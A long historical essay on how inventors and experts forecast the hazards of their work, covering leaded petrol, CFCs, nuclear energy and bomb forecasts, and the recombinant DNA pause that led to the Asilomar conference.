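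In a hot cylinder, tetraethyl lead breaks up into particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the reactions that cause the fuel to self-ignite. The oxide also fouled the spark plugs, so the researchers added a bromine compound that carried the lead out through the exhaust and into the street.

Midgley and Kettering had alternatives to lead. Alcohol and benzene also prevent knock, but only in large amounts. In October 1921 Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol, and he told fellow engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". The main objection was supply. Kettering calculated that replacing all petrol with alcohol would take more than half of American farmland, though a blend would have needed much less. Prohibition made it awkward even to experiment with alcohol. Midgley also expected lead to be very profitable,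 earning three cents a gallon on at least a fifth of national petrol sales, or about $60 million a year.

### What the makers knew

Lead was known to be poisonous, and in 1922 four experts wrote to warn Midgley. One was Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and authority on car exhaust. Another, a German chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Surgeon General asked about public health, Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

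Midgley had lead poisoning that winter. While recovering in Miami, he wrote that poisoning of the public was "almost impossible", because leaded petrol stung the skin and nobody would handle it repeatedly. He also thought the exhaust contained too little lead to worry about.

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. That September General Motors arranged for the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. Under the agreement, the Bureau had to send the company every report in advance for "comment, criticism and approval". In October 1924 the Bureau called the danger to the public "seemingly remote". Critics at Harvard objected that the Bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up.

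By then the concentrated liquid was killing factory workers. Kovarik counts two deaths at Dayton and eight at Du Pont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, which workers called the "House of Butterflies" because they hallucinated flying insects. These deaths attracted little attention. But in October 1924 five men died, several of them in violent delirium, at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, and 44 more went to hospital. Du Pont engineers who visited the plant a month earlier had been shocked to see men opening the reaction vessels and scraping out the residue on an open factory floor. Several authorities banned leaded petrol. On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended distribution.

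The deaths showed how dangerous the pure compound was, but not whether the small amounts of ordinary lead in exhaust would harm anyone.

### The conference of May 1925

The Surgeon General brought manufacturers, doctors and trade unionists together in Washington on 20 May 1925 to discuss leaded petrol, which he had no power to ban. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the speeches.

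Speaking about fuel supplies, Kettering said that Americans would burn 12 billion gallons of petrol that year and that better fuel would allow engines at least 50% more efficient, perhaps twice as efficient. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that giving it up merely out of fear would be an unheard-of blunder. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau replied that it had been no gift of God to the men it killed.

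Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician hired by the makers to protect the Dayton workers, presented the main argument on safety. He said industry should not discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinions", and that the company would stop selling it at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. This put the burden of proof on the critics, although evidence that a slow poison is harming the public can come only after people have breathed it for years. Joseph Aub of Harvard wanted the opposite rule, that someone must first prove the exhaust was not poisonous. He calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of it a year. Since neither side could prove its case in 1925, the outcome depended largely on which rule the government adopted.

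The makers' best evidence was that nobody had found a poisoned motorist after two years of sales. Health officers in Ohio had asked at filling stations and heard of no cases. Henderson thought this proved little, because 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would miss a slight case of poisoning from inhaled lead. Burnham pointed out that the conference had heard of only 30 medical examinations among the tens of thousands of people who handled the petrol.

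Henderson also estimated how much lead people would inhale on busy streets. He and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets, and he calculated that exhaust from leaded petrol would contain about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. A person breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours. If one part in 10,000 of that air is carbon monoxide, the person inhales nearly half a litre of the gas and roughly half a milligram of lead. Henderson cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning, so ten hours on a busy street would supply about half the dangerous dose.

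Henderson's figure works out at about 110 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. The Public Health Service surveyed three large cities in the early 1960s and found averages of only about 1 to 3 micrograms. Henderson had greatly overestimated the exposure, but also the amount of lead needed to cause harm.

His forecast of how the harm would develop was much better. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech he gave that April, in which he said that lead poisoning would come on so "insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American specialist in industrial poisons, said she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even in factories with medical supervision, and asked how anyone could supervise a whole country. She urged the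 chemists to find something else. She said Britain had replaced a poisonous varnish solvent for warplanes during the First World War after only 12 deaths.

One outsider who disagreed with them was Francis Patterson, a former head of industrial hygiene for Pennsylvania. He expected street cleaning to wash the lead harmlessly into New York's rivers.

The critics were also wrong about how often ordinary people excreted lead. Kehoe had tested the excretions of men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had sold leaded petrol, and found lead in all ten whose results he had. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, concluded that something must have gone wrong, because he thought normal people rarely excreted lead. Kehoe's result was probably sound, since later tests also found lead in people with no known exposure, but it did not show that this lead was natural or harmless.

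### The 1926 study

The conference asked for a publicly funded committee of seven experts to report by January. Edsall was one of them. Their investigators examined 252 men, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some drivers had been using leaded petrol for about two years. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) gives the results. "Stippled" red blood cells show dark specks under a microscope and are an early sign that the body has absorbed lead.

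| Group | Men | Exposure | Stippled red cells | Lead poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drove cars on ordinary petrol | 12% of men | No clear cases |
| B | 77 | Drove cars on leaded petrol | 12% of men | No clear cases |
| C | 21 | Handled ordinary petrol | More often than in A or B | No clear cases |
| D | 57 | Handled leaded petrol | More often than in C | No clear cases |
| E | 61 | Worked in factories with lead dust | Over 90% of men | 14 cases, 7 of them slight |

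The study was well designed for its time. One physician recorded each man's work history and gave him a random number, so almost none of the other examiners or laboratory staff knew who had used leaded petrol. The factory workers served as a check that the tests could detect poisoning. Lead in the men's faeces followed much the same pattern as the stippled cells. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol excreted somewhat more lead than those who did not.

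But the study could not show what would happen to the public. It found no cases of poisoning among the 134 men in groups B and D, though a sample that size would contain none about one time in twenty even if the true rate were 2.2%. It included no women or children. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5% of sales in either city, so the drivers in groups A and B breathed much the same street air. The study therefore could not test Henderson's forecast, which concerned streets where nearly every car used leaded petrol.

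The committee understood most of this. It found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, as long as its use was regulated. But it warned that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even small amounts of lead stored in the body might eventually cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. It said that the investigation must continue and urged Congress to pay for it.

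Sales resumed in 1926, but the government did not carry out the long study. For about four decades, most of the research came from Kehoe's laboratory, which was funded by the companies that made and sold the additive. Kehoe maintained that people had always absorbed some lead, that the body got rid of it, and that poisoning began only above 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

### How the dispute ended

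The most damaging evidence against Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He had measured lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, and had found lead contamination all over his laboratory. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels with natural ones, and that the average American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Murozumi, Chow and Patterson (1969) then found that lead in Greenland snow had risen more than 200-fold since 800 BC, most steeply after 1940. Few others could have made such measurements earlier, because, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, methods for measuring small quantities of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

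In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in petrol. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline* recounts that the agency held that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm, which reversed Kehoe's rule. Even then, its staff struggled to find scientists who would support the proposal in public. From 1975, carmakers had their own reason to want unleaded fuel, because lead ruins catalytic converters. Annest and colleagues (1983) found that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the fall in petrol lead. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, although many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

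McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person, and nearly six for people born in the late 1960s. They took blood lead levels from national surveys since 1976, inferred earlier levels from leaded petrol use, and converted exposure into lost IQ points using results from previous studies. The total is uncertain because some of the lead came from paint and pipes, and the early levels are inferred. Tsai and Hatfield (2011) put the worldwide benefit of removing lead from petrol at about $2.4 trillion and 1.2 million fewer early deaths a year. That estimate is much rougher because they extrapolated from studies of a few countries.

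Kettering's forecast about fuel was partly right. Engines became more efficient, but carmakers used much of the gain to make cars larger and more powerful. Sivak and Tsimhoni (2009) found that American vehicles averaged about 14 miles per gallon in 1923 and 12 in 1973.

### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Midgley's other famous invention did harm that nobody predicted. In the 1920s refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. He demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. He was right that it was neither flammable nor poisonous in ordinary use.

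The danger came from the same stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens there. Ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which takes an oxygen atom from ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

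Midgley could hardly have known this in 1928. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer two years later, and chemists identified the relevant chlorine reactions only in the early 1970s. Outsiders did not foresee the problem either. The British scientist James Lovelock, who detected CFCs in air over the Atlantic, wrote with two colleagues in 1973 that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

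The harm from leaded petrol was foreseeable in 1925. Everyone at the conference knew that lead was a cumulative poison and that the exhaust would spread it; they disagreed about the dose. General Motors could have made a better forecast by giving more weight to the warnings from Henderson, Hamilton and the committee. No such experts existed for CFCs in 1928. In that case, measuring where the gas went helped. Rowland took up the problem after hearing of Lovelock's readings, although Lovelock saw no danger in them.

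## Nuclear energy from Rutherford to "too cheap to meter"

The makers of leaded petrol agreed in public that it was safe, and the objections came from outsiders. The scientists who discovered how to release nuclear energy, by contrast, disagreed among themselves at almost every stage. They differed over whether anyone could release it at all, how large a bomb would have to be, how soon the Soviet Union would have one and what nuclear electricity would cost.

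### How a chain reaction works

The nucleus of an atom contains positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. It repels other positive particles but not neutrons, so even a slow neutron can enter it. When a neutron enters a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split into two smaller ones, a process called fission. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts of energy, compared with a few electron volts for the most energetic chemical reactions. It also releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If two of them do so each time, the number of fissions doubles at every step. As the physicist Edward Teller explained in an interview for Web of Stories, one neutron becomes a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty.

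In practice, many neutrons are lost. Some escape through the surface of the uranium, and others are absorbed by impurities or by uranium nuclei that don't split. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, states that a chain reaction occurs only if these losses are smaller than the surplus of neutrons from fission. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, because volume grows faster than surface area. The smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction is called the critical mass. A chain reaction is difficult to sustain in ordinary uranium because 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and only 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits easily.

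Nobody knew about fission until the end of 1938, so the earlier forecasters were arguing about a source of energy without knowing how anyone could tap it.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, head of the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge and the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that atomic power was "moonshine". Printed versions of the remark differ on whether he was describing the technology of 1933 or making a forecast with no time limit. According to Today in Science History, *The Times* reported the next day that he had called the energy "a very poor kind of thing" and had said that anyone expecting power from "the transformation of these atoms" was talking moonshine. *Nature* condensed this to "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history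 of how scientists received the discovery, quotes a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". A 1939 biography has him say that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

The narrower reading fits the experiments Rutherford was discussing. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them from an accelerator. Newspapers had promised the end of manual labour. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. If every proton carried one million electron volts, the experimenters put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got out. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares making power this way to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

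Rutherford also seems to have been less certain than he sounded. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. In a January 1936 lecture, he said neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce slow ones in quantity without using much energy. Fission turned out to meet this condition, because the reaction supplies its own neutrons.

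Some other founders of the field disagreed with Rutherford. Frederick Soddy, who had worked out the nature of radioactivity with him in Montreal, had warned in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", and he expected people to learn how to release the energy. When reporters asked American scientists about the moonshine speech, three agreed with Rutherford, but Ernest Lawrence, inventor of the cyclotron, another kind of accelerator, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau came closest to the answer. He said that charged particles looked hopeless, but that a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more neutrons would be enough. But in 1936 Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose model of the nucleus later helped to explain fission, said that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

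### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. The year before, he had read *The World Set Free*, in which H. G. Wells described atomic bombs destroying cities in a war in 1956. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row and realising, as he crossed, that an element that gave off two neutrons when it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction, though he did not know of any such element.

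Szilard first thought beryllium might sustain a chain reaction, because its published mass suggested that it should break apart. He was mistaken because the published mass of helium, one of the expected products, was wrong. Faulty tables of air pressure had misled the Wright brothers in a similar way. Szilard found no support among British physicists. He also proposed a chain reaction using charged particles to Rutherford, who knew that such particles would hardly ever hit their targets. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office", Szilard told Teller.

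Starting in March 1934, Szilard filed patent applications on the chain reaction, and he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein concluded that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, though popular histories sometimes treat it as a design for the atomic bomb. Its main example was a cycle in which carbon and beryllium pass particles back and forth, including a pair of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. Each reaction led to only one more, so the cycle would not have grown. The version that would have grown, with one neutron in and two out, used beryllium and absorbed energy instead of releasing it. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but Szilard removed the passage. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to ignore the patent at the time. In a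 comment on the post, the Szilard researcher Gene Dannen objected that Rutherford himself had suggested such neutron pairs in 1920, so the idea was not a crank's.

In the last days of 1938, after experiments with indium failed, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. By then Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Over Christmas, their former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. In January, Szilard cabled London asking the Admiralty to disregard his letter. He had the right general idea five years early, but he was no better able than Rutherford to tell whether the element it required existed.

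### The odds in 1939

Once physicists knew about fission, the main question was whether it released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard, now in New York, thought this very likely and wanted to keep the work secret. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to talk to Enrico Fermi, the Italian expert on neutrons who had just arrived at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Pressed for a number, he said ten per cent, and Rabi objected that this was not remote if the result could kill them.

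Fermi's ten per cent is the only number in the dispute, and it comes from Szilard's memory some twenty years later. Early in March Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in an afternoon's experiment, and groups under Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris found them too. Fermi ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. His estimate gives a poor Brier score for that event (0.81), but one event cannot show that he was badly calibrated. The more important disagreement was over what to do about such a chance. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing the possibility down and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

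According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard told the banker Lewis Strauss on 25 January 1939 that fission might lead to atomic bombs but that he doubted it would produce power at a competitive cost.

Bohr gave no odds that a bomb could be built. In February 1939 he argued that slow neutrons were splitting the rare uranium-235 and not the common uranium-238. A bomb would therefore require separating two forms of uranium that are chemically almost identical. The American physicist John Wheeler, who worked with him at Princeton, recalled in *Bohr in America* that on 16 March Bohr said a bomb could be made, but would take "the entire efforts of a country". A letter in the magazine *Inference* adds that Bohr was relieved to conclude that bombs were out of reach in practice. *Niels Bohr's letter* is a draft to the German physicist Werner Heisenberg that Bohr wrote after 1957 and never sent. In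 it he said he had lectured on the effects of such a bomb in June 1939, and had added that nobody knew how soon the technical difficulties could be overcome. These accounts are all recollections, but they agree that he thought a bomb was possible in principle and very hard to build.

Frisch, who had helped to explain fission and had named it, at first thought a chain reaction impossible. He reasoned that if one could happen, the world's uranium deposits would not still be there. John Dunning's group at Columbia did the same experiment within two weeks of Frisch's, confirming fission on 25 January. That night Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!"

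### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum

By early 1940 Frisch was at the University of Birmingham, where he asked another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Earlier calculations had mostly concerned ordinary uranium mixed with water or a similar material to slow the neutrons down. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) explained why such a mixture could not make a powerful bomb. Slow neutrons take about a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, and by then the heat has burst the container and stopped the reaction. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would cause the next fission within a few billionths of a second, releasing much of the energy before the metal flew apart.

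They then estimated the critical mass. A neutron travels a certain average distance, its mean free path, before it hits a nucleus. That distance depends on how many nuclei there are and how large a target each one presents. At the density they assumed, 15 grams per cubic centimetre, uranium-235 has about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimetre, and they supposed that each presented a target of 10⁻²³ square centimetres:

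Mean free path = 1 / (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

Critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 cm ≈ 2.1 cm

Critical mass = (4/3) × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams

Frisch and Peierls suggested about one kilogram of uranium-235 for a bomb. Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) gives the modern critical mass as about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times the critical mass they had calculated. They had greatly overestimated the fission cross-section, which measures how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) puts their cross-section at twenty times the one known in 1940, and adds that they ignored how often neutrons bounce off nuclei without splitting them. Mass depends on the cube of the radius, so a radius about four times too small was enough to produce the error.

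Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass, which made a bomb look much easier to build than it was. They calculated that 100,000 separating tubes would produce 100 grams of fairly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, it would take six days to collect the critical mass they had estimated, but about fifteen months to collect the true one. They were still right that an aircraft could carry a uranium-235 bomb and that no defence against it was likely to work. They also underestimated the explosion, putting it at the equivalent of 1,000 tons of dynamite in the part of their memorandum written for officials.

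The memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, whose 1941 report influenced the American decision to build the bomb. Had the two men calculated 46 kilograms, the government might have taken the idea less seriously, though it is impossible to know. The critical mass was still uncertain in 1942, when the project's leading scientists told Groves how much plutonium a bomb needed and then said the figure was good to within "a factor of ten". Groves described his dismay in *Groves on Making the Bomb*. Bohr's estimate of the effort proved more accurate than the Birmingham calculation, since, as Wheeler pointed out, the bomb took the efforts of three countries.

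### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

After the war, American officials wanted to know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. This should have been easier to answer than the earlier questions, because the technology already existed and the forecasters had built it. The table combines estimates that the historian Gordin collected in *How Long Until Armageddon?* with one from *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory finished that report on 11 June 1945, before the first test explosion.

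| Date | Forecaster | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | Other nations might overcome the American lead in 3 or 4 years | 1948–49 |
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | Up to 10 years | By 1955 |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years for another great power | 1950–65 |
| October 1945 | Szilard | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
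| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years if done in secret, more likely 20 | 1960–65 |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 1951 |
| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | Not "for a long time to come" | None stated |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | At least 4 years, and possibly not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
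| September 1948 | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Everyone in the table except Vandenberg and Franck's group expected it later. Groves, who knew more about the project than anyone, made some of the worst forecasts. He held to his view in June 1948, when, according to War on the Rocks, he wrote that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in under a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints at the end of the war.

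Groves had serious reasons for his forecast. Industrialists who had built the American plants told him how hard it would be to repeat their work. He also knew, unlike most of the scientists, that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin points out that the obstacles Groves identified, including the uranium shortage, were the ones that slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves judged what the Soviet economy could do in normal conditions, and Stalin was willing to sacrifice almost anything else to get the bomb. Groves also seems not to have allowed for Soviet spies inside his own project, although he knew more about them than the other forecasters did.

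Franck and colleagues did not know how much uranium ore the Soviet Union had found, but they thought it very unlikely that a country covering a fifth of the world's land would have no large deposits. This simpler argument from a base rate was more useful than the secret figure of 97%, which covered only the uranium that people had already looked for.

The Chicago scientists may not deserve full credit, because their forecast was vague. They wrote of overcoming a "head start", which may or may not mean testing a first bomb, and in their summary they said only that other countries may have bombs "within ten years". Gordin found the same vagueness in most of the estimates. A forecaster could mean a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947. The CIA's 1948 estimate fits this pattern. In an earlier estimate, quoted in a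 history published by the CIA, the analysts admitted that a forecast ten years ahead "obviously cannot be based on evidence" and had to be a projection from what they knew.

### The Franck Report on the arms race

The Franck Report mainly warned of an arms race and urged against using the bomb on Japan without notice. It predicted that the race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. It argued that secrecy would not prevent the race, since scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and that America's industrial lead would let it build more bombs but would not make it safe. Sixty years later, the Carnegie Endowment article *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) called the report a "prescient warning of proliferation dangers".

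The Franck Report's central forecast was right, and because officials ignored the report, its warning cannot have changed the outcome much. Some of its other forecasts were less accurate. The report predicted bombs equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the first test reached about that size five weeks later, and within ten years both sides had far more powerful hydrogen bombs. It also said that an enemy who feared being outnumbered would be strongly tempted to strike first, and that without a treaty the only protection was to scatter America's cities and industry across the country. The United States did not scatter its cities, and neither side launched a surprise nuclear attack during the Cold War. Frisch and Peierls came closer to what happened when they wrote in 1940 that the only effective reply to such a bomb was the threat of another.

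The report's advice also depended on the claim that a demonstration on a desert or barren island might make an international agreement possible, or that keeping the bomb secret would delay the race. Both claims are hard to test, but the second looks doubtful. Soviet physicists had begun their own work in the middle of the war, and their government had spies in the American project, so the race was under way before Hiroshima.

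### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1939 Szilard confided his doubts about the cost of nuclear power to Lewis Strauss, a banker who later became chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Strauss told a gathering of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage, he predicted fast and safe travel, much longer lives, and an end to great famines.

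Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that Strauss meant power from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, on which the commission had a secret programme. Strauss's son supported this reading. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, reports that he found no evidence for it in Strauss's papers. The speech dealt with fission. When radio reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". A year later, he described fusion power as a very long-range prospect.

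Strauss did say "too cheap to meter", and he was talking about fission. But he told his audience that a serious government body should not make predictions and that he was speaking for himself. People who built and ran power plants had already said the opposite. In 1951, C. G. Suits, General Electric's research director, said that atomic power was "expensive power, not cheap power", and would probably stay unattractive for a long time. After Strauss's speech, the head of an Ohio electricity company called the idea "a myth", and the trade journal *Electrical World* called it a "delusion".

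The critics reasoned that although uranium holds enormous energy in a small weight, fuel is only one part of an electricity bill. Makhijani (2004), a critic of nuclear power, calculated that even with free fuel, households and small businesses would still have paid 85% of the usual cost, and the largest industrial users 60%. That remaining cost covers generating equipment and the network that delivers the power, and a reactor costs much more than the coal-fired boiler it replaces.

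Construction costs were the main problem. American plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their builders' estimates. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which came into service in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion. South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors, controlled costs much better. But no country has made nuclear electricity too cheap to meter, and Terzic (2018) wrote in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* that the promise had "so far gone unfulfilled".

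### Whose view counts as the originators'?

In the autumn of 1945, the people who had built the bomb disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last. Szilard estimated six years and Groves twenty. AI pioneers are similarly divided today over how dangerous their work is. When originators disagree like this, anyone who cites "the originators' view" has chosen one originator's view over another's.

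The disagreements over nuclear energy partly reflected forecasters' expertise and their institutions' interests. Physicists thought the physics was the hard part of a bomb and expected the Soviet Union, which had good physicists, to build one soon. Groves, an engineer who had also built the Pentagon, thought the hard part was the industry. Gordin notes that institutions favored the answers that suited them. The new US Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet weapon early, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it late. The best forecasts of the cost of electricity came from the companies that would have to sell it, which knew less nuclear physics than the Atomic Energy Commission but understood what went into a customer's bill.

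## Genetic engineering and the hazards its founders feared

In 1939 Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work on fission secret. In 1974 the inventors of genetic engineering went further and asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger. They feared that bacteria carrying foreign genes might spread disease or cancer. No such epidemic has followed. Unlike the makers of leaded petrol, they seem to have overestimated the harm their work would do, though the precautions they asked for may have prevented an epidemic.

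### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. Restriction enzymes, which bacteria use against viruses, cut DNA at particular sequences. One of them, EcoRI, leaves a short single strand at each cut, and these "sticky ends" pair with those of any DNA cut by the same enzyme. A scientist can therefore open a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, insert a gene from another species and put the ring into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene every time it divides, which biologists call cloning the gene. Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA from different sources in 1972. A year later Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco cloned recombinant plasmids in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

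### The pause of 1974

Berg had already given up an experiment he planned in 1971, which would have put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course on Long Island, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack then telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the work. Some reassuring evidence already existed. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and specialists at a meeting Berg organised in January 1973 knew of no change in cancer rates among the millions who had received it.

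After Cohen and Boyer's success, other laboratories asked for their plasmids. Some wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he said in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked".

In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The scientists also urged caution in cloning animal DNA, which often contains sequences resembling those of tumour viruses.

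The letter noted that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A new gene might therefore spread among people, animals and plants, and a viral one might make cancer more common. The signatories gave no probabilities, and said that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Their forecast is hard to score because a hazard that never appeared may still have been possible.

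### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. The people who knew most about infection were among the least worried. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease in Britain, and his colleague William Smith presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. When a panel of plasmid researchers proposed strict rules, Anderson asked which of them had experience handling organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted that they probably had too little.

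Other pressures also affected the outcome. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts and government agencies might hold the scientists responsible for accidents. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next day, only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement. Cohen did so because he had not seen the final wording. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, also voted against it, although he had signed the 1974 letter.

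The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* let most research resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk.

| Risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces sprays |
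| Moderate | Cloning DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air |

Scientists were to leave some experiments alone for the time being, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The organisers wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning, and they acknowledged that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they suspected. (OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages.)

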